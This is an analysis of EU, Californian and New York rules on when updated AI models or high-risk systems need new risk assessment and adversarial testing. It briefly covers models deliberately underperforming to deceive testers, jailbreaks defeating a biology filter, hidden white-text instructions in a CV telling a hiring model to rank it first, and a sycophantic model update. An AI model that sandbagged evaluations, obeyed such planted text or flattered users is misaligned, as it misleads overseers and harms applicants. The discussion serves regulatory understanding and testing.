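Testers must first make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They may need to give it more computation, connect tools, fine-tune it or refine their prompts. They must be as skilled at this as the attackers they are worried about. The test set-up must also match how people will use the model, so if an update connects the model to a web browser, they must test it with the browser. Testers must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them by deliberately performing badly.

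The company must then test its safeguards, including against jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks, and the testing must be more thorough the more its case for safety relies on them. This requirement makes adversarial testing hard to avoid under the Code, since Measure 3.2 lists red teaming only as one example of an evaluation method. A company that believes its model lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon has less need to attack its filters than one that accepts the model has that knowledge. As models become more capable, fewer companies can argue that their models lack it. Article 55 requires adversarial testing whether or not the company makes that argument.

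Under the Code, suitable testers might have a doctorate in a relevant subject, have designed a widely used evaluation, or have three years of relevant work experience. They need adequate computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days, about four weeks, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The time needed depends partly on how new the method is, so a team that repeats a familiar test could reasonably take less. A company that made a material change every month and took the full 20 days each time would have its testers at work almost continuously.

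Independent external evaluators, with no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the signatory, must also test the model. A signatory can go without them if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the signatory searched early but found no one qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that finds no one must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

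Which evaluators count as qualified and independent is not yet settled. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office proposed a scoring system to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its responses on 21 October and warned that its views may change as the field develops.

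Measure 1.2 lets a signatory reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". If a company adds a tool for editing code, its earlier study of whether the model can manipulate voters may still hold, but its results on hacking probably do not. The Code lets the company decide which parts to reuse. The updated Model Report must describe how the company ran each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from it. This gives the AI Office some way to check whether an old result fits the new version.

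### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Many updates produce a version that is no more dangerous than the one before. Appendix 2 reduces the burden for these versions by letting a signatory compare them with a "safe reference model".

To serve as a reference for a particular risk, a model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the model well enough, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as advanced models on the EU market when the Code was published. These models could therefore qualify without passing a full assessment under the Code.

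The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. After going through the risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
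3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe the risk is materially higher.

A model that passes needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company need not give outside evaluators free access to it after release. If the model passes for every identified risk, the six-monthly report isn't required either. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still write the Model Report, justify the comparison in it, and reassess the model if the justification fails.

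The benchmarks in the second condition measure capabilities, not refusals. If further training made a model easier to jailbreak without changing its knowledge, its scores would stay the same, and only the third condition could disqualify it. That condition covers differences the company knows about or could foresee, so a company that has not run adversarial tests on the new version may truthfully report that it knows of none. The route therefore suits a smaller or less capable model better than a retrained one.

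One version can also become the reference for the next. If version 2 passes its assessment by comparison with version 1 and the AI Office receives its report, nothing in Appendix 2 prevents the company from comparing version 3 with version 2. Small increases can then add up. If *S*₀ is the first model's benchmark score and each version gains δ points on its predecessor, the score after *n* updates is:

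$$S_n = S_0 + n\delta$$

A model that starts at 60% and gains one point per update reaches 68% after eight updates. The company might call each step minor, although the eight-point total could be a material increase in risk. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its terms in light of its purpose, so a company that knowingly ignored the total would have a poor defence. A company could avoid this problem by comparing each version with the last one that outsiders tested.

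A reference model can also lose its status, perhaps because a new attack shows that its risks are not acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time for a model on the market, but an attack that works on the reference may well undermine the newer model's justification too, in which case the company would need to do a new assessment sooner.

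### A worked example: March to July

Suppose a signatory releases its most capable model on Monday 1 March 2027. Its Model Report gives two reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The model cannot run code on other computers, so it is of limited use to hackers, and a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The report states that the justification would fail if the model became able to run code on other computers or if someone found a reliable way around the filter. The dates below ignore public holidays.

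| Date in 2027 | Event | Full risk assessment | Model Report reaches the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Release | Before release | By 1 March, or by 22 March with an interim report |
| 31 May | The company adds a tool that runs code on internet-connected machines | Before the tool goes live | Within 5 business days of internal approval |
| 14 June | The company loosens the biology filter | Before the change goes live | Within 5 business days of internal approval |
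| 8 July | Researchers publish an attack that defeats the filter | Within a reasonable time | Within 5 business days of internal approval |

For the March release, the company must approve its safety framework at least two weeks earlier, by 15 February. The later date for the Model Report comes from Measure 7.7, which allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report with its justification and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape.

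The May tool changes the model's affordances and meets a condition the company itself listed, so the company can hardly argue that no assessment is due. If the testers need 20 business days, they must start by 3 May. The company may want to reuse its results on biological weapons, but internet access could help with that task too, so it should first check whether they still hold.

The filing deadline is looser than the testing deadline. If the company approves the updated report on Friday 28 May, the AI Office must have it by 4 June, four days after users get the tool. If the company may also use the 15-day delay and adds it to the usual five days, the full report could arrive as late as 25 June. The AI Office never has to approve the change.

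In June, the company loosens the filter because it has been blocking legitimate biology students. Measure 7.6 does not mention filters, but half of this company's justification depends on this one. The company can probably reuse its tests of the model's knowledge and concentrate on attacking the loosened filter. Twenty business days of testing before 14 June would begin on 17 May, while the team is still testing the tool, so it would make sense to assess both changes together and see how they interact.

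A stricter filter would not require a full assessment. But a retuned filter might, for example, block more dangerous requests in English and fewer in Hungarian, so the company needs at least a lighter-touch evaluation to find out whether the new filter is stricter.

In July, the attack meets the other condition in the company's report, even though the company has changed nothing. If testing starts the next day and takes 20 business days, it ends on 5 August. If the company no longer considers the risk acceptable, it cannot leave the model as it is until then. It can repair the filter immediately, because the repair does not weaken the case for safety. If someone has already used the attack to cause serious harm, the company also has a separate duty to report the incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

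Without these events, the first six-monthly report would have been due by 1 September. The company has updated its report since then. The six months probably run from the latest update, because the Code's exception for unchanged models is also measured from the last report.

### Who has signed and what they have published

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. DeepSeek and Meta are not on the list. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Safety and Security chapter assuming that the relevant duties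 would apply to only about five to 15 providers.

A provider that has not signed the Code can show compliance through different triggers, such as a full round of adversarial testing every quarter. But GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* predicts that the Code will serve as a benchmark for non-signatories too. If so, a company like Meta would have to explain to the AI Office why its own triggers work as well as those in Measure 7.6.

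Signatories published several accounts of their compliance in 2026, and their wording does not always match the Code's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released on 28 May, covers both the Code and Californian law. It repeats the test of whether something has materially undermined the case for safety, but it is looser than the Code on three points.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
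|---|---|---|
| Lighter-touch evaluations | Signatories run them continuously, at set trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |
| Every six months | Signatories provide an updated report unless an exception applies | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | No change in capabilities, propensities or affordances | No material change in capabilities |

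Under OpenAI's wording, a model that gained a new tool but no new capability might not need a six-monthly report. The Code would require one unless another exception applied. The published text only summarises the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office, so the full version may be stricter. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may address harmful manipulation better than model evaluations before release. The Code requires model evaluations for every identified systemic risk, and harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always consider.

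Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets a two-part test for later versions of a model. Google runs another critical capability assessment, its main test for dangerous abilities, if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance and Google believes the increase "could materially undermine" the case for safety. This resembles the looser reading of the Code, in which a material change is not enough by itself. Google checks for capability changes when it completes a round of post-training. Adding a tool or weakening a filter involves no post-training, so the test may miss changes that the Code covers, though Google says it also draws on monitoring after release.

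Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". It also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which fits the Code's calendar, and a system card with each new model family. A new model family is a coarser trigger than the Code's material change, because a company may alter a model many times before it launches the next family. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), issued two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, similarly emphasises testing before release and system cards for major releases.

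A company might also try to avoid the Code's deadline by keeping a new version out of Europe. In April 2026, Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models that it did not yet offer in the EU. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be" on offer in Europe. On this view, a company must still assess an update that it withholds from Europe, though withholding it may affect when the assessment is due.

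### Can a signatory judge its own updates?

Almost every trigger in the Code depends on the signatory's own judgement. The company decides whether a change is material, whether it has reasonable grounds for concern, and how long is reasonable. It also pays for the tests and bears the delay, so it has a motive to find that a change is minor. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, similarly criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

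There are still good reasons for this arrangement. The company knows what it has changed and how the model works. A fixed numerical threshold would be easier to enforce, but the Commission's one-third rule for downstream modifiers shows that such a number can be a poor measure of danger. A rule that covered every update would make scarce testers spend time on trivial changes.

The Code also limits a signatory's freedom by making it write down the conditions that would defeat its justification before it knows which updates it will want to release. In the worked example, this would have made it very hard for the company to call the May tool immaterial. Vague conditions weaken this check. "A significant increase in cyber capability" constrains a company much less than a named tool or a benchmark score. The AI Office reads the report and can press for more precise conditions.

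The AI Office also gets some advance notice of changes, because each Model Report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the plan mentions a new set of tools and no updated report follows, the Office can ask why. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as the Commission's first tool for assessing compliance, with formal powers available if the dialogues are not enough. Most disagreements about whether a change was material will therefore probably start in private, and may be settled there.

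The Code requires a clear division of responsibility for risk within the company. One accepted arrangement is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published on 28 October, finds that this part of the Code's rules on responsibility most needs clarification. Such an executive can resist pressure to release an update quickly, but still works for the company that wants to release it.

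The Code is weakest when a company considers a change immaterial, because the company then need not file an updated report and the AI Office receives nothing. Each updated report must contain a changelog, but the changelog explains how and why the report changed and need not list modifications that the company thought too small to report. Signatories must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessments and produce them on request. However, a company may not regard a quick judgement about a filter as a key decision, and the Office has to know enough to ask. A short log of every change judged immaterial, with a sentence of reasons for each, would take little effort and make these judgements much easier to check. The Code does not require such a log, which would resemble the logged disclosures that Abraham and Bucknall propose.

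## High-risk systems in the EU: when a change is a substantial modification

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, to be re-assessed after a substantial modification. This trigger does not apply to general-purpose models, which come under Article 55 and the Code of Practice, and whose modifiers come under the Commission's one-third rule. But many high-risk systems contain a general-purpose model, so one update can raise questions under both sets of rules.

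A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Or the system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

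### The definition in Article 3(23)

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, point 23, a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

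A system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use, and it depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that assessed a tool for hiring shop assistants and then advertises it for hiring pilots may have changed the tool's intended purpose without changing the software.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then starts using it to evaluate current staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this probably a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. Three smaller changes are harder to classify: using the tool for every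 job the retailer advertises, retraining it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, and lowering the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets interviews without altering any code or training data.

The most difficult word in the definition is "affected", because in ordinary language an improvement affects compliance too. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation is narrower, covering only unplanned changes that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The Blue Guide, which informs the AI Act's concept, also uses a changed hazard or a higher level of risk as its test. A regulator that followed the Guide would probably not treat a straightforward improvement as a substantial modification.

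*Recital 128*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets a lower threshold than the Article. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The Article uses "is affected" instead. The difference matters in practice because a provider usually cannot know whether a change has altered accuracy or robustness until it tests the new version. Under the Article's wording, it could test first and reassess only if the results were worse, whereas a plausible risk of worse results would be enough to require reassessment under the recital. The Article should prevail over the recital, but even then a provider needs some test results to justify skipping the new assessment.

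### A new assessment, and sometimes a new provider

*Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the modified system stays with its current user and the provider never sells another copy.

The provider of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. This involves no notified body, the kind of outside organisation that certifies many other products. Among the purposes listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* warns that substantial modifications make providers wait for new certificates, but the provider of a hiring tool doesn't need an outside certificate. This makes the rule cheaper to follow, but it also means that no outsider has to check the provider's tests before the modified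 tool goes into use.

Schnurr points out that the Blue Guide does not require a vendor to repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the modification does not affect.

If a company other than the provider makes the modification, Article 25 makes that company the provider. In Schnurr's example, the retailer would have to assess software that it did not write. Since the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Act has specified what help the original vendor must give the retailer. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system, but it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. Authorities can now fine a vendor that fails to do so.

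This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The vendor of a hiring tool could hardly rely on that exception, because its system is already high-risk. It is less clear how much technical access the vendor must give. If the vendor rents its language model from another company, it cannot give the retailer deeper access to the model than it has itself.

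### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new conformity assessment by planning a change during the first one, because the definition of "substantial modification" excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned at that stage. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) specifically exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must have assessed these changes at the time of the conformity assessment. Medical device regulators use similar plans.

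Suppose a hiring tool adjusts its rankings automatically as recruiters accept or reject its suggestions. The provider could document which signals the tool learns from, how far its scores may move, and which test results would make the provider stop the learning. As long as the tool stays within those limits, its changes are not substantial modifications. If it learns to favour applicants from one neighbourhood more strongly than the documented limits allow, the exemption no longer applies.

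The Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be, so, as Schnurr observes, providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment. A broad one costs more at the start but leaves more room for later updates. A plan that says only that the provider "may update the model from time to time" should not be enough, because the provider has foreseen a change without assessing its effects. However, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own plan, and a weak plan may go unnoticed until a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale, asks to see it.

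### How much adversarial testing a new assessment includes

The Act treats a substantially modified system as new, so its provider must meet the testing requirements again. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to test the system to identify the most suitable risk-management measures and to show that it performs consistently and complies with Section 2. The provider must finish testing before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. It must set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

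Article 15 requires a high-risk system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition summarises these duties as applying throughout the system's lifecycle.

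Unlike Article 55, neither article mentions adversarial testing, but a provider can hardly show that a system resists manipulation without trying to manipulate it. For example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first, and the simplest way to check whether this works is to submit such CVs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of error, such as this hidden text, from non-adversarial causes, such as a shift in the data the system receives. A tool could process an unfamiliar CV layout correctly and still follow the hidden instruction, so a provider needs to test for both kinds of error.

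The provider decides how many attacks to try. Suppose that it sets a threshold of 2% for the share of manipulated CVs that may succeed, and its testers try *n* of them without a single success. A standard approximation gives the highest success rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 50 CVs, the true rate could still be about 6%. The testers would need about 150 clean results to support the 2% threshold. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried, and an applicant may use a different one. For a hiring tool, the Act sets no threshold, confidence level or minimum number of attacks, and does not require independent testers. Unlike the Code, it gives no guidance on testers' qualifications or how much time they should have.

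Some providers can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Since the Omnibus, the AI Act has stated expressly that a high-risk system complies with those requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act. Providers still need separate evidence of the system's accuracy and its performance on unusual but honest CVs.

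### What Article 72 monitoring adds

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether the system still complies. Under Article 3, the aim of this post-market monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 26 also gives duties to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. As a deployer, the retailer must monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions and, where relevant, pass on what it finds.

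Article 72 does not expressly require the provider or the deployer to retest the system, adversarially or otherwise. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for providers of hiring tools, including how they evaluated performance after release, how they use feedback from deployers and incident reports, and how monitoring results trigger corrective action. A provider could answer all of these using logs and complaints, without retesting the system.

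Complaints are a poor way to detect manipulated CVs, though. A rejected applicant rarely learns that someone else's hidden text worked, and the person who wrote it has no reason to report it. If the provider cannot tell from its other data whether the tool still resists manipulation, the duty to evaluate compliance implies a new test. This argument resembles the one about Article 55 and has the same weakness, because the provider is the first to judge whether its data are good enough.

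Monitoring plans may become more uniform. The Commission must adopt guidance and a voluntary template for them by 2 September 2027. These replace the binding template that the original Act required.

### A hiring tool with a new language model

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply and a vendor sells a CV-ranking tool to a retailer. The tool sends each CV to a language model that a third company, the model developer, runs on its own servers. The vendor is the tool's provider and the retailer is its deployer. The vendor assessed the tool with version 1 of the model, and the tool now runs on version 2.

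In the first case, the vendor planned the replacement. Its technical documentation describes the tests that any new version must pass before the switch. One test compares how often the tool shortlists women and men, and the ratio must be at least 0.9. With version 1, the tool shortlisted 20% of the women and 21% of the men in the test set, a ratio of 0.95. If version 2 has a ratio of at least 0.9 and passes the other tests, including the one with hidden instructions, the vendor can switch without a new conformity assessment. If version 2 shortlists 15% of the women and 21% of the men, the ratio falls to 0.71, and the plan no longer covers the replacement. The vendor would have to fix the problem or keep version 1.

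The vendor should rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23), not on the exemption for systems that continue to learn, because the vendor decides to replace one model with another and the change is not an automatic adaptation.

In the second case, the vendor had no plan, perhaps because the model developer unexpectedly retired version 1. Schnurr's ambiguous cases include a similar replacement with a significant effect on predictive accuracy, because the answer depends on which changes were anticipated in the first assessment. If none were, the vendor should presume that a new assessment is due. A new language model can alter accuracy, bias and resistance to manipulation, which makes it at least as significant as the change of operating system in Recital 128. The vendor can probably keep its instructions for human oversight, but it has to measure accuracy and bias again and test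 version 2 against the same attacks.

The vendor may want to try version 2 on a small share of real applications first. Schnurr notes that this could count as either research on the new version or deployment of the modified system. The Act's exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 permits such tests of high-risk systems, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. It would be simpler to run version 2 on applications that the retailer has already decided, because a bad ranking would not affect who gets an interview.

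In the third case, the model developer replaces version 1 without telling anyone and keeps the same name for the service. This is realistic, since DeepSeek kept one model name through ten releases. Article 3(23) refers to "a change to an AI system" and is not limited to changes made by the system's own provider, so a silent update can be a substantial modification. But under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. Read literally, this could make the model developer responsible for a hiring tool it does not know about. It would make more sense for an authority to hold the vendor responsible, since the vendor chose the model and has to monitor the tool.

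| Replacement | New conformity assessment | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, with results inside the documented limits | No | Run the planned tests before switching |
| Unplanned | Yes, if it affects compliance | Test the affected aspects and finish the assessment before switching |
| Silent | Yes, if it affects compliance and no plan covered it | Detect the change, then test and reassess a tool already in use |

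The vendor therefore has to notice the silent update, with help from the retailer if recruiters see odd rankings. Waiting for odd rankings would be careless, and the vendor could instead run a few hundred stored CVs through the tool every night and investigate when the shortlist changes. It can also check the results against the accuracy it has to declare in the instructions for use. If the declared accuracy is 90% and the nightly test shows 84%, the vendor has good evidence that the change has affected compliance.

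A vendor could also plan for silent updates by documenting the nightly test, the limits and a fallback model. An update that stayed within those limits would arguably be a foreseen change. If the model developer lets customers stay on a chosen version, the vendor can turn most silent updates into planned ones.

The vendor's right to information comes mainly from Article 25(4), which requires the vendor and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the vendor needs to comply fully. A breach of this paragraph can lead to a fine. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies, so a model developer cannot easily argue that the paragraph does not cover it. The exception for free and open-source tools does not extend to general-purpose models. Article 53 separately requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep up to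 date its documentation for companies that build on the model.

Neither article expressly requires advance notice of an update. Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies in the supply chain should tell each other about modifications. A vendor could argue that the written agreement must provide for notice because the vendor cannot comply fully without it. But a small vendor has little bargaining power with a large model developer and may get only the developer's standard terms.

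### Dates, and systems already on the market

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a system already on the market by the relevant date comes into scope only if its design undergoes "significant changes" from that date on. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was on the market by then. A vendor that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a hiring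 tool for city councils, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes.

The Act does not define a significant change in design, but under recital 177 the term is equivalent in substance to substantial modification. The two do not match exactly, because an older system may have had no initial conformity assessment in which its provider could have planned for later changes. If the vendor in the example launched its tool in mid-2027 and replaced the language model in March 2028, the vendor would probably have to comply with all the high-risk requirements for the first time. An unannounced update by the model developer might trigger the same obligation before the vendor noticed the update.

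This arrangement spares companies from reworking products that they designed before the rules applied, but it also gives them an incentive to leave those products unchanged. A vendor might keep an old model that is easy to manipulate because switching to a safer one would bring the tool under the rules. However, model developers retire old versions, so a tool that depends on a rented model is unlikely to stay unchanged for long.

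### Missing guidance and disputes over the definition

In June 2026, Schnurr described the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification as still in preparation. The Commission had published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, but these covered only which systems are high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Omnibus also provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 but sets no date for them.

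Schnurr wants the guidelines to say which kinds of change are likely to affect compliance and to give examples that do and do not count. The paper proposes looking at changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation's oversight arrangements. It also suggests learning from the Commission's draft guidance on software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act, where the question is whether an update enables new attacks or makes known risks more likely or more serious. That question would suit the hiring tool well, since a new language model may well be open to new forms of hidden instruction. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats material changes to a system's data as relevant to conformity because data governance is one of the requirements.

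Companies might also choose a technique for its legal classification. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer could adjust a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning and argue that it had not modified the system enough to become its provider, even if the effect was the same. The definition of a substantial modification gives this argument little support, because it depends on the effect of a change and does not mention the method. The deployer might still benefit in practice, because outsiders would find a changed prompt harder to detect than a newly trained model.

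Small updates can add up here, as they can under the Code's "similarly safe or safer" route. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check of whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification, but wants it to weigh this against the extra burden. Schnurr also warns that an expansive definition would discourage companies from improving their systems. This concern is reasonable, though the companies that supported or contributed to the project, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, have an interest in a narrow definition. A yearly comparison with the version the provider originally assessed would catch gradual change with modest effort.

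The definition also covers one system at a time. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. A planned update to the first system makes it more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but it does not specify which of the two providers should run the new tests.

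*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a conformity assessment has no expiry date and no stated level of confidence. This is partly unfair, because Article 9 requires probabilistic thresholds, though each provider sets its own. The paper proposes recording a system's exact configuration and treating any change to it as a modification. That would make modifications easy to identify, but a full assessment after every prompt edit would be wasteful. The proposal would work better as a record-keeping rule, with a new assessment only when tests show that a change matters. It would not catch the silent update unless the model developer disclosed which version it was running. An expiry date would help there, because the vendor would have to retest the tool even if it believed that nothing had changed.

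## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: the developer defines the trigger

The EU's AI Act defines a substantial modification, though the definition is hard to apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a similar phrase without defining it. A developer of the most advanced models must publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of one, and the largest developers must explain how they decide that a model has changed that much. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law doesn't require any particular test, either before the first release or after an update. A company has a legal duty to test again only if it has promised to do so in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow.

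### The duties in section 22757.12

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. An update can therefore bring a model under the law, as it can under the AI Act. A frontier developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

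The main duties are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These items don't concern testing, but a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical report that many developers publish with a major model.

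The framework is the large developer's written policy on catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses test results to choose safeguards, reviews those results before deployment, and uses outside assessors. But the statute requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two weeks before the law's enactment, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to the committee, legislators met opponents' objections by giving up an earlier version's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and its fines of up to $10 million. Without the audits, no outsider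 has to check a company's tests at first release or after an update.

The summaries in the transparency report cover assessments that the company carried out under its framework, so how informative they are depends on what the framework requires. If it requires no new tests for a modified version, the company can truthfully report that it relied on the old ones. Readers would at least learn this and could criticise the company for it.

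The assessments are also limited to catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than $1 billion in property damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. If a company today released an update like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, the new version might well count as substantially modified. However, the report would only have to summarise assessments of catastrophic risks, which would reveal little about sycophancy.

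A company may give a changed model to outside testers without publishing anything first, because the statute's definition of "deploy" excludes access that is mainly for development or evaluation. A separate rule requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. That schedule applies to reporting, so a company that ran no such assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send.

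### Changes to the model and changes to the framework

SB 53 has separate rules for substantial modifications to a company's model and material modifications to its framework. The statute's similar wording makes the two rules easy to confuse.

| Event | Duty under SB 53 | Deadline | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer deploys a substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report | Before or at deployment | Only if the framework requires them |
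| A large developer materially modifies its framework | Publish the new framework and a justification | Within 30 days | None |
| A year has passed since a large developer last reviewed its framework | Review the framework and update it as appropriate | At least once a year | None |
| A developer discovers a critical safety incident | Report it to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | None |

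The annual review resembles the one in the EU's Code of Practice. The incident rule is weaker than Measure 7.6 of the Code because it requires only a report, not a new assessment. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

### Deciding when a model is "substantially modified"

Paragraph (a)(6) of section 22757.12 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The statute doesn't specify what to base this decision on, so one company could use the amount of further training, another a rise in benchmark scores, and a third the judgement of a committee.

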